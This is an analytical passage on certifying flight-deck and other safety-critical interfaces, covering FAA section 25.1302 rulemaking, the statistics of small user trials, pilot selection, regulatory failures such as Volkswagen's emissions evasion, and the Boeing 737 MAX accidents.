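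In the simulator evaluation, a controller tells each crew to fly direct to a waypoint whose name belongs to two places. Three crews in ten select the wrong place, and one of the three activates the route without noticing. The circular sets no error rate that counts as failure. Someone has to decide which of the FAA's possible explanations for such errors applies: the design, procedures or training may need to change, the scenario may be unrealistically hard, or the crews may have had too little training beforehand.

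In this case, the manufacturer attributes the wrong selections to the design, so it adds the distance to each place beside the name and shows the new route as provisional until the pilots have reviewed and accepted it. The FAA cites reviewing a temporary flight plan as a way to catch errors. When the manufacturer repeats the evaluation, the pilots make no wrong selections. However, the FAA warns that a trial without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too simple. If the agency accepts the scenarios, the manufacturer moves on to the formal test.

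Section 25.1302 sets a requirement but gives no criterion or test for meeting it. The manufacturer and the regulator decide on both for each project, including which pilots take part.

### The objection from vagueness

Cessna told the FAA that regulators had little experience with such "highly subjective criteria", and predicted that agencies, and even offices within one agency, would disagree. The FAA answered that disagreement comes from having no criteria. It argued that the rule, the guidance and the agreement with Europe would add structure, and that experience would refine the methods.

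The FAA is right if the comparison is with older rules. These included a ban on "unreasonable concentration or fatigue", which had no standard interpretation. EASA thought a determined applicant could too easily use such general wording to defend a poor design. With a list of tasks and an agreed plan, the applicant and the regulator at least have to argue about the same things.

But Cessna was worried about consistency between offices, and the reply only partly addresses that. Two offices could follow every step for the touchscreen and still disagree about whether one unnoticed error in ten crews is acceptable. The FAA had recognised this gap by 2001. Its proposed policy for certification teams, *Factors To Consider When Reviewing an Applicant's Proposed Human Factors Methods*, listed guidance the agency still had to write, including how to agree whether a design had passed. The agency called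 this especially important for requirements that depend on subjective evaluation. The 2013 circular calls for applicants to satisfy "success criteria" but leaves each project to set them.

Cessna had put a sharper version of the objection to EASA, asking how anyone could quantify "clear and unambiguous" when a control that is clear to one pilot may confuse another. It added that designers and regulators had presumably not considered the controls involved in past accidents unclear when certifying them. EASA replied that this was exactly why it wanted a structured method, which would avoid reliance on one person's judgement, but it did not say how to quantify clarity. Cessna's point about past accidents supports EASA's case, because designers who cannot see their own ambiguities need other people to find them.

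Other complaints about wording had better answers. Raytheon, then an aircraft manufacturer, feared that nobody could make equipment "predictable" when its behaviour depends on traffic and other outside conditions. EASA kept the word and revised the guidance. In the FAA's version, pilots need enough information to know how the system will respond in foreseeable circumstances, which a designer can provide without predicting the traffic.

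Cessna also wanted a list of the errors manufacturers should expect. EASA refused because no list could cover every design and future technology, and said it would reach agreement case by case. The refusal is reasonable, since a fixed list would miss errors specific to a new touchscreen, but it means that a manufacturer learns the full extent of its obligations through negotiation.

### Cost, and who is qualified to judge

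Cessna expected to spend heavily on human factors specialists and on the more methodical process. The FAA replied that it expected every applicant with a new large aircraft, including Cessna, to seek European approval and so have to meet the same requirements anyway. The US rule therefore adds little cost or safety, and the FAA accordingly claimed no additional safety benefit for it.

The argument does not show whether the requirements are worth their cost. EASA had predicted that initial certification would cost more and that fewer late design changes and easier training would bring savings, but it had decided that a full impact assessment was not feasible. The US cost analysis therefore relied on a European rule whose costs EASA had described but not quantified.

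Garmin, which makes flight-deck electronics, told the FAA that "very few applicants have truly complied with the EASA rule". It said many manufacturers had noted higher costs, and that most projects modify existing aircraft, which often stay under older rules. The FAA answered that a modification would cost more only if both its maker did not seek European approval and the changed-product rule brought section 25.1302 into the certification basis. The FAA said the economic evaluation of the changed-product rule had already accounted for those costs.

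This is the FAA's weakest reply. The changed-product rule dates from 2000, so its evaluation cannot have estimated the cost of a requirement that the working group proposed in 2004. At most, it justified applying newer rules to significant changes in general. The reply also does not refute Garmin's main claim. The FAA reported a review which found that manufacturers already met the European standard or intended to, but those that only intended to may not yet have complied. Garmin's claim, as the FAA quotes it, gives no figures, so the record does not show how many already complied.

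Both companies also asked who would make the findings of compliance. The FAA can authorise engineers outside the agency to make them, but Cessna pointed out that no established category of authorisation covered human factors, so applicants might have to wait for the agency's few specialists. The FAA largely conceded this. It was still defining the roles of its own specialists and planned to limit outside engineers' authority until they had gained experience, but it gave no date for full delegation.

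The agency added that complying with the European rule also made these costs unavoidable. That misses Cessna's point, because the European rule does not cause a shortage of specialists in the United States. The caution about delegation is easier to defend, because few people could have had enough experience with a new rule to judge whether a crew's error came from a bad screen or a bad scenario.

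### How detail returns through guidance

The rule fits on a single page, while the FAA's circular runs to more than fifty. Its guidance on touchscreens covers gloves, smoke, feedback after each entry and delays in the system's response. The steps for entering a clearance should follow the order in which air traffic control gives it. Pilots should not have to touch an empty part of the display to make something happen. Letters should meet the minimum size in a standard from SAE, an engineering standards body, and abbreviations can come from a list by the International Civil Aviation Organization. The circular also repeats the limits on red, amber and yellow from section 25.1322.

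Many of these details come with an alternative, but the alternative usually takes more work to justify. If the manufacturer labels a key with a standard abbreviation, it can cite the list of standard abbreviations. If it uses a dustbin icon instead, it should show that pilots work as quickly and make as few errors as they would with a text label, or that any difference has no unacceptable effect on safety or workload and does not confuse the crew.

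Like other guidance, the circular is not binding, and in it the FAA warns that rigid standardisation can obstruct innovation. But non-binding status may make little difference to an applicant. In its 2001 policy, for example, the FAA said it was not setting a binding norm, then told applicants to expect officials to consider the policy when making their findings.

A manufacturer has strong reasons to follow the circular, but no guarantee that doing so will be enough. The FAA reserves the right to demand more evidence or a different design if it becomes convinced that following the guidance would not achieve compliance. The circular's discussion of controls also mixes means of compliance with industry best practice, which the FAA had criticised in EASA's draft, and an applicant who cannot tell the two apart will probably follow both.

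For familiar features such as labels and colours, the guidance works much like a prescriptive rule with an equivalency clause. This is a judgement about incentives, since the rulemaking documents do not record how often manufacturers choose an alternative. The effect is weaker for new features. The circular cannot specify the best way to choose between two waypoints on a screen that nobody has built yet, so the manufacturer has to work from the tasks and the trials.

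Precedent may constrain designers more than any written rule or guidance. Bombardier complained to EASA that the process seemed to reward manufacturers for keeping old systems with poor human factors, because improved systems would face rigorous new requirements. Honeywell saw an "inherent penalty" for technology leaders. EASA amended the guidance to clarify that novelty alone need not bring extensive scrutiny. The change helps with simple innovations, but less with the touchscreen, which is both new and closely tied to the autopilot. The manufacturer could keep a mediocre keypad by submitting a statement of similarity, but must run simulator tests with crews to replace it with something better.

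## How to test whether people perform safely with an interface

To test an interface, an organiser asks people who resemble its future users to carry out tasks with it, including emergencies, and records what they do. The organiser has to choose the people and the tasks, and decide how many mistakes are acceptable. Under Section 25.1302, each aircraft project makes these choices for itself. Regulators of reactors, medical devices and cars have made some of these choices in advance.

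### Four tests compared

For flight decks, the most detailed advice on choosing pilots for tests is *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). For reactor control rooms, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a review manual, NUREG-0711. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance in 2016 on testing medical devices with users. For built-in car screens, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction* in 2013. None of the four is binding.

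| Interface | People tested | Tasks | Basis for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight deck | Three to five crews, preferably working airline pilots | Scenarios in a simulator or aircraft | The regulator's judgement of the errors observed |
| Reactor control room | Crews of licensed operators | Normal running, faults and accidents in a full simulator | Limits fixed beforehand for selected measures |
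| Medical device | At least 15 people from each group of users | Every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm | Analysis of each error and its cause |
| Car screen | 24 drivers | A single task, such as entering an address | Limits on how long drivers look away from the road |

The reactor test covers the most at once. A crew runs a simulated plant with its displays, alarms and procedures, while evaluators check, for instance, whether the reactor stays within its limits and whether the crew acts in time. Under NUREG-0711, some measures decide whether the design passes, while others, such as workload ratings, help explain the result. The regulation behind it only requires a control room whose design reflects the state of the art in human factors. Part 53, which the NRC proposed in 2024 for new kinds of reactor, would extend a similar requirement to every place where people help keep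 safety functions available. This would include panels outside the control room, but the proposed wording sets no criterion or test.

In a trial of a medical device, a nurse might set the dose on an infusion pump while observers watch, then answer their questions about mistakes and near misses. The FDA sets no acceptable error rate. The manufacturer has to explain each serious error and consider whether a design change would prevent it. If one of 15 nurses sets the wrong dose, the manufacturer may therefore redesign the pump, or it may argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

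The car test measures attention rather than success at the task. NHTSA applies it to tasks such as phoning, navigation and entertainment that drivers do by eye and hand on built-in devices. It wants drivers to finish each task with glances of no more than two seconds and no more than twelve seconds of looking away in total. One version repeatedly blocks the driver's view of the screen to imitate glances back at the road. The test uses 24 drivers, with equal numbers of men and women from four age groups. NHTSA also ran an experiment with 72 participants to assess its proposed pass criteria. Glances are easy to time, but they are only one step towards a crash, and the test does not cover phone conversations that distract drivers while their eyes stay on the road.

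### What a small trial can show

Most of these trials are small, and a clean result from a small trial proves less than it seems to. Suppose every user has the same chance p of making a dangerous error, independently of the others. The chance that all n users avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean trial, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

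p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 users, the limit is 18%. A trial of 15 nurses could show no errors even if nearly one nurse in five would set the pump wrongly, though this is unlikely. For larger trials, the formula is close to 3/n, so lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 users without an error.

| People or crews tested | Highest error rate compatible with a clean trial | Chance of seeing an error that 1 in 10 make | Chance of seeing an error that 1 in 100 make |
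|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 45% | 41% | 5% |
| 15 | 18% | 79% | 14% |
| 24 | 12% | 92% | 21% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Small trials are still worth running, because they reveal the flaws that lead many people into error. If a display misleads one crew in three, the chance of seeing the error at least once is 70% with three crews and 87% with five. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) states that trials with pilots are not meant to produce statistics on the probability of error.

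The flight-plan touchscreen in the previous section shows how easily people can overinterpret a good result. Three crews in ten chose the wrong waypoint in the first trial, and none did after the redesign. Suppose the second trial also had ten crews and the redesign made no difference, so that three of the twenty crews would have made the error with either design. All three would be in the first trial by chance about one time in ten, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The evidence is weaker for the more dangerous error, activating the wrong route without noticing, which one crew in ten made in the first trial. If the redesign had not changed that rate, there would still be a 35% chance that none of ten new crews would make the error.

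When a test allows some failures, whether an interface passes still depends partly on chance. Suppose a car screen passes if at least 21 of 24 drivers stay within the limits, and let q be the share of all drivers who would do so. The chance that exactly k of the 24 drivers succeed is C(24, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(24 − k), where C(24, k) is the number of ways to pick k drivers from 24. The chance of passing is the sum of these chances for k = 21, 22, 23 and 24.

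| Share of all drivers who can use the screen acceptably | Chance that the screen passes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 85% | 50% |
| 75% | 12% |

A bare pass, in which 21 of 24 drivers succeed, shows at 95% confidence only that at least about 71% of drivers can cope with the screen. A maker might still present it as proof that almost nine in ten can, because 21 out of 24 is 87.5%. A maker can also repeat the test. A screen that suits 85% of drivers has a 75% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and an 88% chance in three, so a pass means little unless the maker must also report failures.

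These figures assume that attempts are independent. A trial in which 15 nurses each set the pump 20 times is much less informative than one with 300 nurses, because a nurse who misreads the pump once will probably misread it again. The figures also assume that people behave in the trial as they would at work. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they probably notice an alert sooner than a crew six hours into a quiet night flight.

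Small trials can still be acceptable because they are rarely the only evidence. If a new pump has the same keypad as one that thousands of nurses have used for years, the trial mainly has to show that copying the keypad introduced no new problem. This argument is good for familiar designs, but there is much less other evidence to supplement a trial of a new kind of interface, including most of those through which people will oversee AI systems.

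### Who should take part

With so few participants, the results depend a lot on who they are. Existing guidance called for manufacturers to use representative pilots but gave no detailed explanation of how to select them, which GAMA set out to provide.

For a certification test, GAMA ranks working airline pilots first and the test pilots who help to develop new aircraft last. For early development, the order is usually reversed. Development test pilots have flown many types of aircraft and are trained to spot poor design, so they are good at criticising a prototype. However, a display that would mislead an airline pilot may not mislead them. GAMA also excludes anyone who helped to design the interface or write the scenarios, because pilots cannot react naturally to a failure they planned. The regulator's own pilots may take part if they meet the same condition.

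GAMA recommends testing a mix of captains and first officers, including some pilots with close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000, because inexperienced and experienced pilots may make different errors. It suggests including pilots from at least two or three linguistic or cultural backgrounds, if practical, when labels or wording matter, and pilots near the shortest and tallest heights the design must accommodate when reach matters. The two pilots in a crew should come from the same airline, so that differences in company procedure are not mistaken for problems with the display.

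Five crews cannot cover all of this, because they contain only ten pilots, of whom perhaps two have few flying hours and two learned English late. A varied group is more likely to include someone who runs into a problem, but testers can learn almost nothing from two pilots about how common the problem is among similar pilots. The FDA's approach is better in this respect because it counts each group of users separately, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 15 of each.

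GAMA also lets a manufacturer use one "confederate" pilot, who knows the script, with three to five others who do not. The confederate could deliberately enter a wrong waypoint to test whether the other pilot notices. This lets experimenters create a rare situation when they need it, but the two pilots don't cooperate as they normally would, because one is acting. The regulator has to agree to the use of a confederate.

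Participants need enough training beforehand that their mistakes can be attributed to the design rather than to a lack of training. The training must not dwell on a particular alert, or the crews will expect it. Training the participants is fair to the manufacturer, since section 25.1302 assumes trained crews. But it also makes the design look better than it will in service, because participants encounter the failure soon after training, while an airline pilot may encounter it years later.

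Airline pilots have drawbacks as subjects too. Repeated emergencies tire them and can damage their confidence, and they may learn a response in the simulator and then use it in an aircraft where it is wrong. They are also expensive and hard to recruit. GAMA's advice lets applicants weigh how representative the subjects are against cost, availability and confidentiality, in discussion with the regulator. This is realistic, but GAMA's working group consists largely of people from aircraft and equipment manufacturers, which also pay for the tests, so the regulator has to decide when a cheaper sample is no longer good enough.

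### Predicting errors before a trial

Five crews will almost never make an error that one crew in a thousand makes, and prompting them to make it could spoil the trial. GAMA therefore recommends that a team with expertise in human factors, flying, system design and safety look for errors on paper first:

1. Break the crew's work into tasks, such as raising the landing gear.
2. Go through a list of error types for each task. One published list has eleven, including omitting the task, doing it too early, using the wrong control and misreading information.
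3. Describe what would happen if nothing stopped the error, and rate how severe the result would be.
4. Identify the features of the aircraft that would stop the error or limit its effects.
5. Rate the severity again with those features included.

If a pilot moves the landing gear lever to "up" while the aircraft is on the ground, the aircraft would drop onto its belly unless something stopped the error. If the software ignores the lever on the ground, the error has no effect and is acceptable. An error's worst result is rated on a scale of no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. In normal flight, GAMA accepts an error whose worst result is major, which can mean a significant increase in workload, because the aircraft can still fly on and land safely.

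A feature can lower the rating by blocking the effect of the error, helping the crew notice and correct it, or helping them cope with the consequences. A guard over a switch does not lower the rating, because it only makes the error less likely. If the rating is still hazardous or catastrophic after the manufacturer has considered every practicable feature, the manufacturer may use the guard to argue that the error is no longer "reasonably expected in service" and so falls outside the rule.

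This last step is the weakest part of the method. GAMA agrees with the FAA that nobody can reliably predict how likely a crew error is, yet this step uses a judgement about probability to decide whether to exclude the most dangerous errors. Some such judgement is unavoidable, because otherwise a flight deck would have to survive a pilot operating any control at any moment. GAMA's examples of errors to exclude are reasonable, such as reaching for the overhead panel when the intended control is in front of the pilot. But excluding an error is much harder to justify when only a plastic cover prevents a tired pilot from causing a catastrophe.

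GAMA also sets no pass mark for errors that crews make while responding to a failure. It reasons that the failure already has its own severity, which the error cannot reduce. Instead, it refers manufacturers to another rule, which requires designs to minimise errors that could create additional hazards. Errors in responding to a failure include misreading the warning and shutting down the wrong engine during a fire, so the method gives least help with the errors that matter most for alerts. GAMA also recommends considering one error at a time, which leaves out combinations.

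The quality of the analysis depends on the team. GAMA wants a method that would lead different teams to similar results, but it relies on each team to judge whether another team would agree. A manufacturer could check this judgement with fairly little effort by having a second team analyse a few of the same tasks.

Paper analysis can cover even very rare errors, but only if somebody thinks of them, so trials are useful for revealing fairly common errors that nobody anticipated. Trials can also test the assumptions in the analysis. For example, showing a new route as provisional on the touchscreen helps only if pilots look at it before accepting it, which a simulator trial can check. GAMA advises paying most attention where such features reduce an error's severity from catastrophic to major.

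GAMA does not require the team to count every error that crews make in a trial. The team may reject an error if it decides that the crew lacked the right training or that the equipment was faulty. This is sensible with an early prototype, but it also lets a manufacturer dismiss an awkward result, so the regulator needs to see the rejected errors as well as the accepted ones.

### How performance-based regimes have failed

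On 1 January 1993, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the aim was to make the building sector more innovative and efficient. Builders began to use cheaper cladding, and from the mid-1990s water got into the walls of thousands of homes. Cost estimates in Mosley's *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (2025) range from $11.3 billion for 42,000 buildings to $23 billion for 89,000.

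May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, attributes the crisis mainly to a lack of accountability. Drawing on an official inquiry, he cites too little detail about keeping out moisture and a lack of approved methods for doing so. Bennear and Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, say the code had no weatherproofing requirement. The 1991 act behind the code did not specify inspections during construction. Developers could choose between the local council and a private certifier, and could build where the council was lenient. Neither councils nor certifiers could judge the new cladding, and May calls the result "a race to the bottom".

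May does not think that the performance-based approach caused the leaks. Similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes, but he argues that those places dealt with the problem before it became a crisis. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until the code was updated. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, also question whether the performance-based law was to blame. Mosley adds causes that had little to do with the law, including the end of a government apprenticeship scheme and a 1995 change to the timber standard that allowed builders to use untreated pine. The timber change loosened a rule about materials, so it was also a failure of prescription.

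May's explanation of the leaks is persuasive, but the performance-based approach may still have contributed to them. A poorly trained inspector can check whether a builder used the prescribed cladding, but judging whether an unfamiliar cladding will keep water out for decades takes expertise. Weak certifiers therefore do more damage when the rule leaves the method open. May himself calls accountability for results the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation.

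In the Volkswagen case, by contrast, there was a precise limit and a standard laboratory test. On-board software apparently detected when a car was connected to the test equipment. Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution on the road as everyone had assumed from the legal limits. The company evaded the limit for seven years. Regulators found out only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

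They should have been alert to the possibility. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines also met their emissions limit in a laboratory test that averaged results over more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. The US environmental regulator alleged that the engines' computers adjusted the fuel mix on the road to make the engines more responsive. The companies disputed this but settled, agreeing to pay $83 million, according to the blog Notice & Comment.

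A test can also mislead when nobody cheats. Early American air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, then killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Coglianese gives another example in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. Regulators required medicine containers that children could not open, and manufacturers produced containers that adults could hardly open either. Adults then left them open, which made it easier for children to reach the medicine. The regulators had tested whether children could open the containers but missed the effect on how adults used them.

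### Which failure threatens interface tests

Interface tests without a fixed pass mark are the most vulnerable to the kind of failure seen in New Zealand. On flight decks, the regulator can authorise the manufacturer's pilots to decide whether a design complies. If the people judging the trial are inexperienced or too close to the manufacturer, they can explain away each error as bad luck, bad training or an unfair scenario. Aviation has protections that New Zealand's home buyers lacked. The regulator normally approves the pool of pilots, and a manufacturer cannot take its aircraft to a cheaper certifier. But those protections depend on the regulator having enough specialists, and Cessna doubted that it did when the FAA introduced section 25.1302.

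The remedy is to set the criteria before anyone sees the results, as NUREG-0711 does for selected measures, and to have people outside the project judge the errors. The criteria could list errors that would require a redesign if even one crew made them, such as activating a wrong route without noticing. They need not include an error rate, which a trial with five crews could not verify.

When designers know the pass mark and the tasks in advance, the greater danger is that they optimise for the test. An interface could conceivably include software that recognises a test, as Volkswagen's apparently did, but a manufacturer hardly needs it. A car maker could divide one long task into several short ones that each stay within twelve seconds. An aircraft manufacturer that has agreed six failure scenarios with the regulator will, in good faith, improve the displays for those six and may neglect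 other failures.

Regulators can counter this by keeping the exact scenarios to themselves. Manufacturers would have reason to object, since they could then fail late in a project, when changes are expensive, for reasons they could not foresee. To address this, a regulator could publish the range of tasks and failures and draw a few from it for the final test, much as a driving examiner publishes the skills that candidates need but chooses the route on the day. The regulator should also require participants who have not seen the interface before and a report of every trial, including the failed ones. To avoid the mistake with the medicine containers, it should include some scenarios that cover ordinary work, since a display that is excellent in an engine fire could make routine navigation harder.

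Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's evasion, and the equivalent for an interface is to record how people use it after approval. The NRC already does something similar for whole plants, using indicators that May describes, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns and how often safety systems are unavailable. An airline could record how long crews take to respond to each alert and how often they silence one without acting. For common alerts, a large fleet could soon supply the 300 cases that are impractical to collect in a simulator trial. Service data will help much less with rare emergencies such as engine fires, so evidence on those will have to come mostly from simulators.

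## The Boeing 737 MAX as a test of both approaches

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and all 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, and all 157 died. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, which updated an old design with larger engines.

In some conditions those engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. On both flights one sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

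Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* attributes the crashes mainly to the poor design of MCAS and Boeing's decision not to tell pilots about it. Two FAA decisions about the interface also contributed. The agency excused the MAX from parts of the modern alerting rule and accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond at once to this kind of fault. These decisions failed for different reasons, and the same remedy would not have fixed both.

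### The exception from the alerting rule

Boeing's other airliners have a central screen that shows the pilots colour-coded messages about what has failed. The 737 has an older arrangement in which lights come on at the top of the instrument panel, and the pilots then look for details among the switches, dials and lights overhead.

The changed-product rule allows an exception where a newer rule would add little safety or be impractical, and Boeing made both arguments about section 25.1322. It put the cost of compliance at more than $10 billion. It also cited three fatal 737 accidents in the previous decade in which investigators had found the alerting system to be a factor, and pointed out that it had made a specific fix after each. But those accidents are also a good reason to replace the alerting system.

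Press accounts of the exception don't list the paragraphs it covered. According to Aviation Week, it concerned the parts of the rule that give pilots specific cues and troubleshooting guidance, beyond lights and sounds. That sounds most like paragraph (a), which requires alerts to help the crew identify a problem and decide what to do, but the exception may also have covered the ranking of alerts in paragraph (b) or other design requirements. Which paragraph it covered matters for judging the two approaches, because paragraph (b) is a prescriptive requirement, while paragraph (a) states the result that the rest of the section is meant to achieve.

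In 2020 Congress told the FAA to commission an independent study of how it certifies new versions of old aircraft. The FAA gave the work to MITRE, a non-profit that does engineering research for the government. MITRE finished its report in March 2022, and the Seattle Times made it public that June. According to the newspaper's account, republished by AviationPros as *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* (2022), MITRE called the decision to grant the exception "inherently flawed" and described the exception as "a critical link" in the chain of events that led to the accidents.

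MITRE gave two reasons. The more direct one is that the old system confused the pilots with many alerts and did not help them find the cause. The other is that a new alerting system would have removed Boeing's reason to play down MCAS. It would have required simulator training for pilots, which Boeing wanted to avoid because it adds to airlines' costs. A more open review might then have exposed MCAS's dependence on a single sensor.

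The argument about incentives is plausible, but each step is a guess about what Boeing and the FAA would have done. The argument about confusion has better evidence, but that evidence does not show that a modern alerting system would have saved the 737 MAX aircraft. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with a central system for failure messages, crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. French investigators concluded that the crew could not diagnose the problem quickly from the messages, which appeared one after another, or connect it to the right procedure.

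Paragraph (d) of the modern rule, which requires a way to suppress a malfunctioning alert, might have helped more directly. On the MAX, the false sensor reading set off the stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall (lose lift). It shook throughout the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After the accidents, regulators in Europe and Canada allowed pilots to silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA did not, because it feared that finding the breaker would distract pilots from flying.

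### Whether stricter rules would have prevented the exception

The failure was in deciding which rules applied to the MAX. A stricter version of section 25.1322 would not have helped, because the FAA could have excused the MAX from that version too.

Congress had asked MITRE to assess two ways of tightening that decision. One would set a time limit, after which any new version of an old aircraft would need an entirely new certification. The other would require the FAA to document every exception publicly. MITRE rejected both. It calculated that a new certification would add about $750 million to the cost of a derivative aircraft, and found no evidence that derivatives had been less safe than all-new designs. Public documentation would require six more FAA employees, and MITRE could not identify any safety benefit.

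These findings are compatible with its criticism of the MAX, since derivatives can be safe on average even if one was a serious mistake. But the finding on documentation is hard to accept. MITRE also concluded that the FAA could not effectively evaluate Boeing's $10 billion estimate, and observed that such a sum could pay for developing a new aircraft. If the FAA had published the estimate, other engineers could have challenged it.

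MITRE instead proposed that the FAA identify the safety-critical features of a design, including crew alerting, and negotiate with the manufacturer over how to certify each one. An FAA safety engineer, speaking anonymously to the Seattle Times, objected that Congress's proposals "drew a line in the sand", while MITRE's would leave critical decisions to negotiation between managers. The exception for the MAX supports his objection, because it was also decided case by case.

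A performance test could have improved that decision. Boeing claimed in effect that a modern alerting system would add little safety, and the FAA could have asked for evidence. Airline crews could have handled the same failures in two simulators, one with the old panel and one with a central message screen. If crews with the old panel had taken much longer to find the cause, the FAA would have had a good reason to refuse the exception. If they had done equally well, Boeing would have had a better argument than its record of fixes. The comparison would have cost far less than either figure above, but it would have been useful only if the scenarios included failures that set off several alerts.

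### What Boeing assumed about pilots

When a manufacturer assesses an aircraft's safety, it classifies each failure by its consequences. The classification determines the safety requirements for the equipment, procedures and training. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the middle level of the five-level scale described in the previous section. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how Boeing reached that classification.

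Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unintended movement of the tail from the turning of a wheel beside them, the change in the flight path or the heavier force on the control column, and would immediately act to reduce that force. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault with a memorised procedure, and to need no exceptional skill or strength. The main step in that procedure is to cut off the electric motor that moves the tail, using two switches between the pilots.

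These assumptions were not unusual. In its guidance on flight testing, the FAA told manufacturers to assume "immediate action" by the pilot, and Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls on all its models.

Boeing checked the assumptions with pilots in a simulator. It made the tail move at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have moved it, and evaluated how the pilots responded. It did not simulate a cause for the movement, because it wanted to know how pilots would respond whatever the cause. The pilots in the test therefore encountered a much simpler situation than the airline crews later did:

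| Cue | Boeing's simulator test | The two accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Tail moves and its wheel turns | Yes | Yes |
| Control column becomes heavier | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker warns of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that the two airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that the two altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard classification.

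### Several alerts at once

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same false reading, stick shaker and alerts. They countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was making them automatically. The captain used the cut-off switches to stop the motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately and cut it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

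The next day's crew countered MCAS more than twenty times in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few movements. After that accident, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include the effects of a false reading and an instruction to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them after the second movement. But the nose was still too low, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight recorder showed brief electric movements shortly before the crash, which suggests that the motor was on again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

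The NTSB found that the three crews had responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. The combination of alerts did not prompt any of the crews on the accident flights to start the runaway-stabiliser procedure when the stabiliser first moved. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. It did not judge the pilots in its report. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said the investigators had found a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and the experience of crews facing several alarms at once.

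Several alerts at once make a failure harder to handle. They compete for the crew's attention, and research cited by the NTSB suggests that this can exceed a person's mental capacity and narrow what they attend to. They may also call for different procedures. A crew with a shaking control column and two airspeeds that disagree has good reason to start the unreliable airspeed checklist, although the stabilizer trim is the more urgent problem. An FAA team had already reported in 1996 that the variety of secondary warnings in some aircraft made it hard for crews to identify the primary failure.

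### Whether a better test would have caught the problem

A better performance test would probably have revealed the problem, and it need not have been large. Suppose that a share q of all crews would respond as Boeing assumed. The chance that none of three crews would do so is (1 − q)³, which falls below 5% when q is above 63%. The three flights are therefore hard to reconcile with more than 63% of crews responding as assumed. Even at 63%, a simulator trial with five crews and the full set of alerts would have had a 90% chance of including at least one crew that did not:

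1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.90

This calculation treats the three flights as a random sample of crews, but they were not one. Investigators study flights that go badly, and two of the three crews flew for the same airline. Pilots in a simulator also expect trouble, so they might have done better than the airline crews. Still, the error was apparently common enough to appear in a small trial, unlike the one-in-a-thousand errors in the previous section.

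Without a pass mark, though, a manufacturer could still blame the slow responses on poor training. The industry has at least recognised the problem. GAMA (2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the MAX accidents, and its working group covered topics including assumptions about crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots.

Prescriptive rules about displays would have done less, because the stall warning could have met every rule on color, loudness and distinctness and still been false. A prescriptive rule about the test would have addressed the mistake directly if it had required the manufacturer to simulate the underlying fault, with every alert it sets off, whenever a safety assessment depends on what pilots will do. The NTSB recommended a similar improvement to performance testing for the MAX and all other large US-certified aircraft. It also recommended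 a new prescriptive rule, asking the FAA to develop design standards for systems that help pilots identify the most important failure, and then to require those systems.

An inspector could have found one defect in the MAX without either approach, by comparing the aircraft with Boeing's own design. Boeing intended the "AOA DISAGREE" message, which indicates a difference between the two angle-of-attack sensors, to be standard. But on the aircraft as first delivered, it worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, according to a document that the Senate Commerce Committee published. This alert came closest to identifying the faulty part, although nobody can be sure that a further message would have helped the crews.

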